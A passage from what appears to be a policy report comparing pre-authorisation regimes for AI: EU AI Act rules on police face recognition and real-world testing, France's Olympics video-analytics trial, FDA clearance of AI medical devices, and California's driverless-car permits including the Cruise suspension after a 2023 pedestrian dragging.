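If the reviewer refuses authorisation, police must stop at once and delete all the data, results and outputs. This is a strong remedy for the thousands of people whose faces matched nobody. It does less for a person the system has picked out, because officers will remember the name and may have made an arrest. Article 5 leaves it to other law whether a court may use evidence from the arrest. If courts admit such evidence, police lose little by starting before authorisation and being refused.

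### The figures that Article 5 requires

Outsiders need a record of decisions, not just the Act's wording, to judge how strictly reviewers apply the Act. Article 5 requires a partial record. The two regulators in each country must report annually to the European Commission using a template that includes the number of authorisation decisions and their results. The Commission must then publish an annual report based on the combined data.

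These figures would be enough to calculate an approval rate, though that measure has limits. The Act doesn't require the template to cover how many requests police changed or withdrew before the decision, how long the review took, or how often police used the urgent route. As with the US surveillance court, the figures could depend heavily on whether they include drafts. Combining countries' figures may also make a lax authority hard to spot if others are strict. The Commission designs the template and could ask for more. The share of requests made after use had begun would be particularly useful, because it would show how often police still seek authorisation before use.

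### Searches of recorded footage

The Act treats police face recognition very differently depending on whether officers search camera images immediately or the next day, even if the images are the same. Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024), a legal commentary on this distinction, asks in its subtitle whether the ban on live identification is "much ado about nothing".

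Article 26(10) covers police searches of recordings for a particular person suspected or convicted of a crime. Police must request authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours, and they do not need an emergency to justify asking afterwards. Either a court or an administrative authority may decide. The administrative authority's decisions must be binding and open to challenge in court, but Article 26(10), unlike Article 5, does not require the authority to be independent. If the court or authority refuses, police must stop the search and delete the personal data connected with it.

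A large exception also lets police make an initial identification of a potential suspect without authorisation, if they rely on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. This seems to cover an officer who searches a photograph database to name a robber filmed by a shop camera. Police may never use such systems in an untargeted way, but under the exception they judge for themselves whether the facts are good enough. They must note each use in the case file and send regulators annual reports, which do not have to include the number of authorisation decisions.

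Police could avoid the stricter rule by relying on the weaker one. If they expect a court to refuse live identification at a demonstration, they could film the crowd and search the footage later for a named suspect. The Act's definition of "real-time" includes short delays to prevent this, but doesn't specify how many minutes count as short.

The 2026 amendments postponed Article 26(10), along with other provisions, to 2 December 2027. For systems already in service on that date, the high-risk duties apply only if the design changes significantly, although public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A police force could therefore put off the authorisation rule for more than a further two years by keeping its existing system.

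### Testing AI systems on the public

Article 60 covers companies that want to test a high-risk system in real conditions before putting it on the market. For example, an employer might let a developer's unfinished software rank real job applicants. The developer must send a testing plan to the market surveillance authority and get it approved. Where national law recognises silent approval, the plan counts as approved if the authority does not answer within 30 days. Elsewhere, the developer must wait for a decision.

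Police cannot treat an authority's silence as permission to use live face recognition. Article 60, which covers real-world testing, leaves the prohibitions in Article 5 in place, and Recital 35 describes the authorisation of live identification as "express and specific".

The 2026 amendments widened the scope of Article 60 but did not postpone it or change the 30-day rule. The article had covered the sensitive uses listed in one annex to the Act, and now also covers AI in many regulated products, including medical devices. Other laws on testing those products still apply, so a company testing a medical device would need the approvals that medical law requires even if the regulator's silence counted as approval under the AI Act.

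The amendments set a different procedure for another group of products, which now includes machinery. Under the new Article 60a, a member state that wants to allow tests must first adopt a framework for them, and the developer and the authority must agree on the plan. The article includes most of Article 60's safeguards but not its 30-day rule.

| Procedure | Who approves | Can the activity start first? | If the reviewer does not answer | Status |
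|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live identification, Article 5 | Court or independent authority | In an emergency, with a request within 24 hours | No authorisation | Applies since February 2025 |
| Search of recordings, Article 26(10) | Court or administrative authority | Yes, with a request within 48 hours | No authorisation | Applies from December 2027, later for some older systems |
| Real-world test, Article 60 | Market surveillance authority | No | Approved after 30 days, where national law allows it | Not postponed |
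| Real-world test, Article 60a | Authority for the product | No | No agreed plan, so no test | Depends on a national framework |

### How silent approval changes the reviewer's incentives

When an activity needs express approval, a reviewer who ignores an application blocks the project. The applicant complains, the backlog grows, and the agency's managers can cite that backlog when they ask for more staff. Silent approval removes this pressure because applications are approved after 30 days, even if nobody has opened them. An official who wants to refuse a test has to find a fault and defend the decision to the company, but can approve it by doing nothing, without putting their name to the decision.

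The effect on scrutiny can be put in terms of *d*, the chance that the reviewer refuses a bad application. If *r* is the share of bad applications that the reviewer examines before the deadline and *p* is the chance of refusing a bad one after examining it, then

*d* = *r* · *p*

Suppose 50 plans arrive in a month, five of them bad, and the authority has time to examine 20. If it chooses the 20 at random and refuses 90% of the bad plans it examines, *d* is 0.4 × 0.9, or 36%, and about three of the five bad plans go ahead. If it skims all 50 first and its 20 include all five bad plans, *d* is 90% again. An authority with a deadline therefore needs a good way to sort applications, but it can sort them only by what the applicants have written.

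The deadline also gives a developer with a weak plan a reason to make it long and hard to follow, since confusion uses up the reviewer's time. The authority might respond by sending a brief question on day 29. Article 60 refers only to "an answer" and does not specify whether a question counts as one. If a question counts, the deadline puts little pressure on the authority. Otherwise, an authority that still has doubts on the last day must either refuse the plan or let it be approved.

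A good argument for silent approval is that, without a deadline, an authority can end a sound project by not responding, and a small company is less able than a large one to survive the wait. This argument is strongest where a mistake does little harm and is easy to undo. The safeguards in Article 60 are meant to create those conditions. Participants must normally give informed consent and may withdraw at any time. Developers must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions and must report serious incidents. They are liable for damage and can be inspected without notice.

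Some of these protections are weaker for police tests, which might worry people most. Police tests can go ahead without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, as long as the test does not harm the people involved and the developer deletes their data afterwards. They are also registered only in a non-public part of the EU database, so outsiders can't look for problems that the authority missed. A test can initially last up to six months, but the developer can extend it for another six without a second approval by notifying the authority and explaining why.

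Article 60 does not require authorities to publish how many plans they approved by not replying. Without that number, an approval rate would count plans nobody had opened together with those that had been examined.

### France's video surveillance trial

France has tried a related kind of pre-authorisation on a technology less intrusive than face recognition. Its law of 19 May 2023 on the Paris Olympics allowed software to analyse images from security cameras at large sporting, recreational and cultural events until 31 March 2025. The software looked for eight kinds of incident, such as an abandoned object, a fire, a weapon or a dangerously dense crowd. The law prohibited face recognition and any other use of biometrics.

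A prefect, the national government's local representative, had to authorise each use in advance, for up to a month at a time. In *Rapport d'information*, their review for the French Senate, Dumont and de La Gontrie (2025) report that the Paris police, the national railway company SNCF, the Paris transport operator RATP and the town of Cannes used the software 47 times at about 30 events, with about 800 cameras. An approval rate can't be calculated from the number of deployments, because it doesn't show how many requests prefects received, changed or refused.

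A more basic problem with the Paris police's authorisation is that no outside body had to agree to it, so it was not pre-authorisation in the ordinary sense. According to a complaint by the campaign group La Quadrature du Net (2024), the police prefect, who heads the Paris police, authorised them to use the software for the Olympics after one of their own directorates had asked for it. Article 5 of the AI Act would rule out such an arrangement for live face recognition, since it requires authorisation from a court or an independent authority.

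The order covered 26 July to 11 August 2024, but the prefect did not publish it until 30 July. La Quadrature du Net objected that people who lack information about surveillance cannot know how it works or what rights they have. Dumont and de La Gontrie note that the prefect had signed the order on time and that the prefecture blamed an internal failure for the delay. The official evaluation committee found this one breach of procedure but judged compliance satisfactory overall. The CNIL, the data protection authority, made six inspections during the Games and three afterwards. It had not closed those files by early 2025, but it told the senators that users had generally kept to the purposes the law allowed.

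The software was fairly good at detecting people in forbidden areas, movement in the wrong direction and excessive crowding, uneven with abandoned objects, and very poor at detecting fires and people who had fallen. Its alerts led to only eight interventions on the ground, seven by the SNCF and one by the Paris police. The Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025) also reports that it was difficult to count the incidents the software had missed. This makes it harder for a reviewer to judge how well the surveillance works, and therefore whether it is proportionate.

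A strict reviewer might have withdrawn the functions that failed. The Paris order for the Olympics covered seven of the eight kinds of event. It probably left out weapons, which only Cannes tested, and so included fires and falls. The prefect may not have known in July 2024 how badly fire and fall detection performed. But prefects could have asked for results at each monthly renewal, and it would be useful to know whether any did.

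### The dispute over the trial

All the bodies that used the software wanted to keep it or at least extend the trial. They mainly argue that people cannot watch so many screens. The SNCF has about 70,000 cameras and only a few dozen operators, according to the Comité d'évaluation. Users also complained that an interior ministry official had to supervise every stage of setting up the software, which left them too little time to adjust it. By their account, the safeguards contributed to the poor results.

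In 2022 the CNIL warned that automated detection of suspicious behaviour changes the degree and nature of public surveillance, and that Parliament therefore needed to legislate, but it did not call for a ban. France's national human rights commission, the CNCDH (2024), raised concerns about the trial a month before the Games and wanted very strict limits on any live biometric identification.

In a briefing for members of Parliament, La Quadrature du Net (2023) rejected authorisation itself. It argued that nobody could show the software was necessary and proportionate for the Olympics, that legalising it one use at a time was a dead end, and that Parliament should ban it. If that is right, careful review of each request would not help, because every approval makes the technology more normal. The eight interventions support the group's doubts about necessity, but they are weaker evidence for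 a ban, since software that works badly in a first trial may improve.

Dumortier (2026), a legal adviser to the CNCDH writing in the magazine of France's Human Rights League, notes that, according to members of Parliament and the committee, the software did not contribute significantly to the Games' security. But the Games were a poor test of the software. The CNCDH's *Les libertés à l'épreuve des grands événements* (2025) describes an unprecedented security operation with a very large police presence, and officers would have noticed many incidents without an alert.

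The committee concluded that the trial, as it stood, had not infringed public liberties, though the public had been poorly informed. It left the trial's future to politicians. Dumont and de La Gontrie thought the results too limited to justify either keeping or abandoning the software, and recommended a longer trial with better training, public information and evaluation. Parliament returned to the question with a bill for the 2030 Winter Games in France. A paper on that bill from the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, discusses using the software at those Games too.

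## Clearance of AI medical devices by the US Food and Drug Administration

French prefects authorised video software before anyone knew how well it could detect a fire. The FDA, by contrast, can demand evidence of performance before a company sells a medical device, but for nearly all AI devices it asks whether the product is equivalent to an older one. A company can often show this without a new trial on patients.

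The FDA's list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries in September 2026, up from 1,451 a year earlier, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. About three-quarters are for radiology, such as software that looks for signs of a stroke on a brain scan. The FDA regulates only a subset of AI health care applications as medical devices, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), so a lot of medical AI never reaches the agency.

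### Three routes to market

Premarket approval is the most demanding route and applies to the riskiest devices. The company must give reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective, usually with clinical data. De Novo classification is for devices with low or moderate risk and no comparable product on the market. The company must again show that the device is safe and effective in its own right, and if the FDA agrees, the agency creates a new category for the device.

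In the third route, 510(k) clearance, the applicant chooses a device already on the market, called the predicate, and shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to it. The two must have the same intended use. Their technology may differ if the differences raise no new kinds of safety questions and the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate.

A 510(k) is officially called a premarket notification, but it is a form of pre-authorisation because the company may not sell the device until the FDA has found it equivalent. By the end of 2025, 1,376 of 1,430 listed AI devices (96%) had come through this route, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*.

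### A 510(k) from filing to decision

FDA's *Quarterly Update on Medical Device Performance Goals* (2026) gives the status, as of 30 June 2026, of the 3,966 applications the agency received in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025. The figures cover all kinds of device, not just AI devices.

Staff first have 15 days to check that a file is complete. In that year 7.2% of files failed the check, though most of them passed on a later attempt. If staff miss the deadline, the file goes forward anyway, as 40 did. This resembles silent approval, but only for entry into the review. If staff miss later deadlines, the company still can't sell its device until it gets an answer.

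The failure rate at this check was 5.4% in the year that began in October 2023, down from 20.5% two years earlier. That October, the FDA began requiring companies to use an electronic form that prompts them for missing items. The form probably explains much of the fall, so fewer rejections at this check do not necessarily mean that staff became less strict.

A reviewer then compares the device with its predicate. Within 60 days, the reviewer should tell the company whether informal questions will be enough or the agency needs to formally request more information. A formal request pauses the review period, and the company normally has 180 days to reply. The FDA aims to decide 95% of cases within 90 days, excluding these pauses. It agreed this target with the industry, whose fees help pay for the reviews.

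The agency met the target. The average decision took 76 days of the agency's time and 66 days of the company's. About 40% of decisions came between days 85 and 90, which suggests that the deadline affects the length of a review at least as much as the difficulty of the file does.

### Clearance, refusal and withdrawal

A company can withdraw its application at any time, and the FDA deletes an application if the company stops responding. The table shows what happened to the applications that passed the first check.

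| Outcome by 30 June 2026 | All 510(k)s | Radiology 510(k)s | De Novo requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files accepted for review | 3,867 | 497 | 62 |
| Cleared or granted | 83.6% | 91.8% | 45.2% |
| Refused | 3.7% | 1.0% | 11.3% |
| Withdrawn | 5.9% | 3.6% | 8.1% |
| Deleted | 4.1% | 2.2% | 16.1% |
| Pending or otherwise closed | 2.7% | 1.4% | 19.4% |

The agency's published clearance rate for 510(k)s is 95.8%, but it counts only submissions that ended in a finding for or against equivalence. The rate drops to about 86% if withdrawn and deleted submissions count as failures. Some companies withdraw for commercial reasons, but others do so because they expect a refusal.

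The radiology office, which handles most AI devices, refuses very few applications, but its reviewers do ask companies questions. Its applications went through an average of 1.82 rounds of review, compared with 1.69 for all 510(k)s, and at least four in five spent time waiting for the company to respond. The figures don't show whether the answers changed the device, the claims on its label or only the paperwork, so they can't be used to calculate the modification rate.

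De Novo requests succeed much less often. Of the 72 that the FDA accepted in the previous fiscal year, all now decided, it granted 40% and refused 25%. This shows that the FDA is willing to refuse devices when it has to judge them on their own merits. The difference between the routes may also reflect the applications, since new kinds of device probably fail more often than close copies of old ones.

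### Chains of comparison

A device that enters the market through De Novo can become the predicate for later 510(k)s, as BioSpace's *How AI-enabled Software as Medical Devices are Reshaping Regulatory Routes and Medicine* explains. Each device cleared this way can then serve as a predicate for others. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026) warns that gaps in evidence can spread along these chains, because many predicates have had little clinical testing.

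Suppose the first device detects 90% of strokes and its successor detects 88%. The company tests the successor on stored scans from 300 stroke patients, which gives a margin of error of about 3.4 percentage points either way, so the test can't reliably distinguish 88% from 90%. If each new device is compared only with the one before and loses another two points, the fifth successor detects 80%, even though every comparison looked acceptable and nobody submitted false evidence.

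A reviewer could prevent this by comparing every new device with the first one, or by setting a minimum level of accuracy. Requiring equivalence to an earlier device works better for products whose behaviour is easy to predict from their design. Two AI models may have the same purpose and similar software but perform differently at a new hospital because they were trained on data from different patients.

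### The clinical evidence behind cleared devices

*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) examined the public record for 691 AI devices cleared up to 2023. The record included any components of a study for only 368 devices (53%), and six had a randomised trial. Of the 305 devices with a description of how the data were collected, 252 relied solely on past records. The median reported sample size was 300. Demographic information about the people studied was available for only 31 devices, so a hospital could rarely tell whether those people resembled its own patients.

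The study of 1,357 devices cleared up to 5 December 2025 searched for trials as well as publications. It linked 34 devices, or 2.5%, to registered prospective trials, which follow patients forward in time. Twelve had posted results, and three had been tested for their effect on outcomes such as death, illness or hospital readmission. Companies led 32 of the 34 trials, according to TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits*.

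These counts probably understate the evidence, because a company may give the FDA more than appears in the public summary and a search can miss a trial that isn't clearly linked to a device. A mortality trial would also be excessive for software that measures the volume of a heart chamber. But for software that ranks patients by urgency, accuracy on stored scans is not enough evidence, because the benefit depends on how doctors act on the ranking.

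### Recalls

A company can recall a device by removing it from the market or by correcting it in place, for example with a software update. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024. They found 182 recalls affecting 60 devices, and 79 of those recalls (43%) came within a year of clearance, about twice the share reported for all 510(k) devices. Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109 of the recalls.

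Although 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, only about 3.4% of the devices were recalled that soon, because most were never recalled and some were recalled several times. Still, better testing before clearance might have found faults that appeared so early.

Lee and colleagues also found that devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). They adjusted for the type of company, the period of clearance and the medical specialty, but not for whether the product included hardware.

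Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices to August 2024 and found that 43 had been recalled, after a median of 458 days. Devices without a clinical performance study were recalled more often, at a rate of 7.8% compared with 2.6% for those with one. Companies had recalled 12.1% of products that combined software with hardware and 2.1% of standalone software.

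Much of this threefold gap disappeared once Ren and colleagues accounted for other features. For a typical device with no reported safety problems, they estimated the risk of recall within a year at 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped heavily. Missing evidence may therefore be a warning sign, but neither study shows that more trials would have prevented the recalls.

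Ren and colleagues also found that the problems most often reported for recalled devices concerned how people used them, which a test on stored scans is unlikely to reveal. Recalls are an incomplete measure of harm, because if software misses a tumour and the doctor misses it too, nobody may ever trace the mistake to the device.

### Approving future changes in advance

A company that significantly changes a cleared device normally has to submit another 510(k). AI developers may want to retrain a model several times a year, so in December 2022 Congress gave the FDA express authority to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The plan lists the intended changes, assesses their risks, and describes how the company will collect data, retrain the model and test it. The company can then make those changes without applying again if it follows the plan.

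For example, a plan might let a company retrain stroke software for a new model of scanner if the new version still finds 90% of strokes in a set of test scans. The FDA reviews the choice of test and the pass mark. It does not review the new training data, the test results or the finished version before doctors start using it. The company also judges for itself whether a change fits the plan. FDA inspectors can audit the records later.

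A good test can still let a bad update through if the company uses it often enough. Suppose it catches 95% of harmful updates, and the company produces ten harmful ones over the life of the device. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The risk grows if the company keeps reusing the same test scans, because it may gradually adapt the model to them.

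FDA guidance requires a later applicant to compare its device with the version of the predicate that the agency reviewed, even if the predicate has since changed under its plan. This limit is useful because it prevents unreviewed updates from becoming the basis for clearing other devices.

These plans are a reasonable way to handle small, predictable changes, and they let a company fix a known weakness quickly. They work less well for changes whose effects are hard to define in advance, because nobody can write a reliable test for such changes.

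### How the agency treats new drugs

The FDA gets involved much earlier with a new drug. The company must submit its plans before testing the drug on people, and may begin after 30 days unless the agency objects. The company and the agency usually discuss the main trials before they start, including which outcome to measure, what to compare the drug with and how many patients to enrol. The law requires "substantial evidence" that the drug works, from adequate and well-controlled investigations, which usually means randomised trials.

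The drug trial is designed for the approval decision, and the company can't easily wait for the results and then choose the outcome that makes the drug look best. But a device company that tests its software on stored scans may be able to choose which existing collection to use.

The FDA has also become more open about why it refuses drugs. It explains its objections in a "complete response letter", which it long kept confidential. In July 2025 it published more than 200 of these letters, for drugs it had since approved, and in September it promised to release new ones promptly. Outsiders can now compare the agency's objections with the company's account of them. The FDA's public 510(k) database lists clearances, so it is much harder to learn why a device was not cleared.

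### How expected review shapes an application

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written extensively about the FDA, helped develop a theory of this kind of regulation. In his 2007 model with Michael Ting, described earlier, a firm decides how much to experiment and whether to submit, so the applications a regulator receives depend on firms' strategies.

A simplified example shows how this might produce the thin evidence behind AI devices. Let *V* be the value of approval to the firm, *k* the cost of a trial, and Δ the amount by which a trial raises the chance of approval. If approval is the firm's only concern, it will run the trial when

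Δ · *V* > *k*

Suppose approval is worth $20 million and a trial costs $5 million. If a device already has a 95% chance of clearance without a trial, a trial can raise that chance by at most 5 percentage points. It is therefore worth at most $1 million, and the firm skips it. Now suppose the regulator refuses every device that has no trial. A firm with a good device might have a 70% chance of approval after a trial, which makes the trial worth $14 million, so the firm runs it. A firm that privately suspects its device is weak might have a 15% chance, which makes the trial worth only $3 million, so the firm gives up.

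A demanding rule therefore produces better evidence and strengthens deterrence before review begins. Firms may also run trials for other reasons, such as persuading hospitals and insurers to pay, but the small number of trials found for AI devices suggests that these reasons are often not enough to make firms run them.

Carpenter and Ting predict that when firms experiment only briefly, large firms will have more wrongful approvals. The recall data allow a rough check of this. In Lee and colleagues' data, publicly traded companies made 53% of the AI devices but accounted for 92% of recalls. This is weak support for the prediction, because publicly traded companies are not always large, a recall does not prove that the approval was wrongful, and companies with more customers have more people to notice faults.

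Review can also change how a firm works internally. Experts on the FDA and AI, whose discussion is summarised in the AI Now Institute's *FDA for AI* (2024), thought that stronger record-keeping duties would make AI companies examine their own practices and give enforcers material to use later. These benefits don't depend on how often the regulator refuses an application.

### Would the model suit frontier AI?

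In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carpenter and Carson Ezell define approval regulation as minimum requirements for experiments combined with a government licence that depends on the results. By this definition, a 510(k) based on stored scans and a comparison with an older product is a weak form of approval regulation, even though the company needs permission to sell.

Carpenter and Ezell identify several ways in which frontier models fit the drug model poorly:

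- It is hard to say what the product is. A drug has a fixed formula, while developers and users can alter an AI model, connect it to other software or use it for a new purpose.
- Some harms are deeply uncertain, so that nobody can list them or estimate their probability. An experiment needs a defined outcome to measure.
- The risks may spread beyond the people who use the product. A drug trial on patients captures most of a drug's direct harm, but a test with willing users of an AI model might miss the harm it could do to others.
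- Several companies may share responsibility. One trains the model, another adapts it and a third puts it to use, so a licence for the first covers only part of the activity.

Approval regulation should therefore work best for a stable product with a defined use, harms that experiments can measure, and one company able to control them. Stroke-detection software fits that description fairly well, but a general-purpose model doesn't. The authors expect better testing methods, and experience with other kinds of AI regulation, to make some of these problems easier to solve.

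*Certified Safe* is more favourable to requiring approval for frontier models but also recommends preparatory work before a government imposes such a requirement. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) likewise draws lessons from the agency rather than treating it as a template.

The FDA's record with devices suggests a further danger for AI oversight. To avoid delaying each new model, a government might let developers show that it was equivalent to the previous one. Any weakness in the first evaluation would then carry through the chain of comparisons, and a new capability could appear that no earlier test had covered.

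### The cost of delay

Review can also cause deaths by delaying useful products. The regulator has a reason to give these deaths too little weight, because people harmed by an approved drug can be identified and their families can complain, while the number of people who would have lived with earlier access can usually only be estimated statistically.

*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* applies this argument to AI. It argues that delaying a frontier model could do even more damage than delaying a treatment for one disease, because models have many safe and valuable uses, including reading scans and finding software vulnerabilities, and may be current for only 10 to 15 months. The average 510(k) takes 141 days in total, or about four and a half months. A delay that long would use up about a third to nearly half of such a model's useful life.

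Whether the delay is worthwhile depends partly on the quality of the review. As before, let *b* be the share of bad applications and *d* the chance that the reviewer refuses a bad one. Suppose a bad product would kill *H* people before its withdrawal, a good one would save *L* lives a year, and review takes *T* years. If wrongful refusals and the deterrence effect are left out, review saves lives overall when

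*b* · *d* · *H* > (1 − *b*) · *T* · *L*

If *b* is 10%, *H* is 200, *L* is 40 and *T* is 141 days, the delay causes about 14 deaths per application, and the review must catch about 70% of bad products to prevent as many. A reviewer who catches 90% saves 18 lives, while one who catches 10% saves only two with the same delay. Routine approval is therefore a poor compromise between safety and speed if it takes as long as a careful review.

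The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If people can keep using last year's model during the review, *L* should include only the new model's added benefit. If a bad model could cause a catastrophe, *H* might be so large that even a small chance of preventing it would justify months of delay. People who disagree about approval for frontier models often disagree about *H*, which no clinical trial can measure.

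A regulator can also shorten the review and rely more on monitoring after a device is on sale. The FDA (2026) published a discussion paper in August on devices that use generative AI. According to The Medical Futurist, it had not yet authorised any such device. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards.

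That exchange is safe only if companies find and fix faults quickly. When Lee and colleagues finished collecting their data, 108 of the 182 recalls were still unresolved, 20 of them after more than three years. The researchers suggest requiring prospective evaluation, or granting clearances that expire unless the company supplies confirming data. An expiring clearance would let patients use a promising device early and still give the company a strong reason to collect the data.

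## Driverless car permits in California and the Cruise suspension

California's approval of driverless cars is provisional, much like a clearance that expires without fresh data. Companies earn permits in stages and must report on how their cars behave, and the state can withdraw permission with immediate effect. In October 2023 it suspended the permits of Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that ran a driverless taxi service in San Francisco.

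### Permits from two agencies

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a driverless car may use public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) separately decides whether it may carry passengers. The DMV's rules for tests with a safety driver, a person at the wheel who can take over, date from 2014. Its rules for driverless tests and for deployment, meaning public use, took effect in 2018, according to Paso Robles Daily News' *DMV authorizes WeRide to test driverless vehicles in San Jose*.

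| Permit | What it allows | What the company must provide |
|---|---|---|
| DMV, testing with a safety driver | Tests on any public road in the state | An annual report that includes each time the driver took over because of a fault or other concern |
| DMV, driverless testing | Tests with nobody at the wheel | A plan for dealing with police and firefighters, constant monitoring, trained remote operators, and a report of any collision within 10 days |
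| DMV, deployment | Commercial and public use | A description of the places, hours, speeds and weather in which the car will drive, which the DMV must approve |
| CPUC, driverless deployment | Fares and shared rides | A DMV deployment permit and a Passenger Safety Plan |

The CPUC also runs pilot programmes in which companies may carry passengers but not charge them.

In April 2026 the DMV made its permits harder to get. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must now drive 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it applies for deployment. It must also write a safety case, a structured argument that its hardware, software and operations are safe. The company produces this evidence itself. The DMV's summary of its criteria for driverless cars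 includes no equivalent of the road test with an examiner that a person must pass to get a California driving licence.

The CPUC doesn't test the cars either. Its staff check that the measures in the Passenger Safety Plan are reasonable and cover the required subjects, such as how passengers will find the right car, call for help or deal with a hostile stranger. In *Resolution TL-19145* (2023), the agency acknowledged that its rules set no criteria for operational performance and did not make approval depend on a company's past record.

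### San Francisco's objections

In December 2022 Cruise asked the CPUC for permission to charge for driverless rides anywhere in San Francisco at any hour. It could already give free driverless rides throughout the city at all hours, but could charge only in part of the city between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. A refusal would therefore have kept the limits on where and when Cruise could charge, but would not have taken its cars off the streets.

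City transport agencies protested. They had counted 92 unplanned stops reported in emergency calls between late May and December 2022, most by Cruise cars. Some cars had blocked buses and light rail vehicles. One had obstructed a fire department vehicle on its way to an emergency, and another had run over a fire hose. The city wanted the CPUC to keep driverless taxis out of downtown and off the roads at peak hours, let fleets grow only in steps, and publish data on whether the cars were ready. Companies had filed operating data with the CPUC, but the public could see only redacted versions.

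CPUC staff treated the city's filing as a comment rather than a proper protest, because a protest may not reopen an earlier CPUC decision or rest purely on policy objections. The agency found the incidents "concerning" but called the city's examples anecdotes. It also refused to limit hours, area or fleet size, because the DMV had authority over the cars' technical ability and had already approved them to operate throughout the city at all times of day.

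The city had also calculated, apparently from four collisions in about 790,000 miles, that Cruise's cars were involved in injury collisions much more often than average human drivers. The CPUC replied that the sample was tiny, that a safety driver had been in the car in three of the four collisions, and that another road user had hit the Cruise car from behind in three of the four. The CPUC was right about the sample size. Four collisions in that distance is about five per million miles, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.4 to 13. But the same data couldn't show that the cars were safe either, and the CPUC still wrote that Cruise had "maintained a good safety record".

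On 10 August 2023 the commissioners approved the request by three votes to one, along with a similar request from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless car company, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares* (2023). The city's transport agency, SFMTA, had complained that the draft decision rested only on a safety plan that was complete and seemed reasonable. By that standard, which is close to routine approval, a company with a DMV permit and an adequate plan would have passed almost regardless of what its cars had done on the road.

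### The collision

Less than eight weeks later, at about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing a street in downtown San Francisco. The impact threw her in front of a Cruise car with no one inside. The Cruise car braked hard, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour.

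The Nissan's driver fled. Cruise later told federal regulators that its software had misclassified the impact as a side collision. Moving out of traffic makes sense after a side collision, but the Cruise car should have stayed where it was.

### What Cruise told its regulators

In January 2024 Cruise (2024) released the findings of an investigation that it and General Motors had commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel. The firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. It found that an engineer had posted news of the dragging on an internal channel at 3:45 a.m. on 3 October, and that more than 100 employees knew of it before the company briefed officials later that day.

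Cruise staff did not begin any of the briefings by explaining the dragging. They planned to play a 45-second video, let it "speak for itself" and answer questions. They were preoccupied with press reports that wrongly blamed their car for the first impact, and they told officials about the Nissan but not about the dragging.

| Who was briefed on 3 October | What happened | When they received the full video |
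|---|---|---|
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator | The presenter paused the video at the moment of impact and never resumed it | The same day |
| DMV and highway patrol | The two sides disagree about which video they saw, but nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging | 13 October |
| CPUC | A phone call that left out the dragging | 19 October |
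| City transport, police and fire officials | They watched the full video several times and asked why the car had moved | Shown on 3 October |

The DMV says the video it saw ended when the car first stopped. Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had probably played the full video, or tried to, over a poor internet connection, but a forensic check of the presenter's computer was inconclusive. One Cruise employee at the meeting agreed with the DMV. Others recalled that a colleague had been relieved when the officials did not notice the dragging.

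A similar dispute concerns the phone call to the CPUC. The Cruise employee who made the call remembered offering to show the video, and some internal messages support him. In a declaration filed by the CPUC (2023), the analyst who took the call swore that the employee had made no such offer.

Quinn Emanuel found that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead regulators, and blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude. That finding deserves some caution, because the firm was examining its own clients and interviewed none of the regulators. But even on the account most favourable to Cruise, the DMV left the meeting without knowing the most important fact about the collision, which Cruise knew.

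The DMV depended on the permit holder for facts as much as the surveillance court depended on the FBI, but it learned of the car's second movement from another government agency. On 10 October it demanded footage from nine cameras. Three days later Cruise showed it a six-camera version that left out the low front views, which captured the dragging most clearly. DMV officials objected, and Cruise uploaded the full video the same day.

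### The suspension and the penalties

On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits with immediate effect. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) explains that the company kept its permit for tests with a safety driver. California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) stopped the commercial service on the grounds that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The second ground allows the DMV to act against a company for hiding a problem even if engineers still disagree about the cause.

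Cruise could ask for a hearing within five days, but a request would not delay the suspension, and police could impound any car that kept operating. The order set no end date. To get its permits back, Cruise had to explain the root cause of the accident and why it had not shared complete footage, and show that it had tested a remedy. Under CPUC rules, losing the DMV permit automatically suspended Cruise's permission to carry passengers in driverless cars.

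Three days later Cruise told NHTSA it was pausing driverless service in all its markets. On 2 November it filed a recall of 950 driving systems, with a software update that would have kept the car still after the October collision. In December it announced it would cut its workforce by 24%. Eleven employees involved in the briefings had left by late January.

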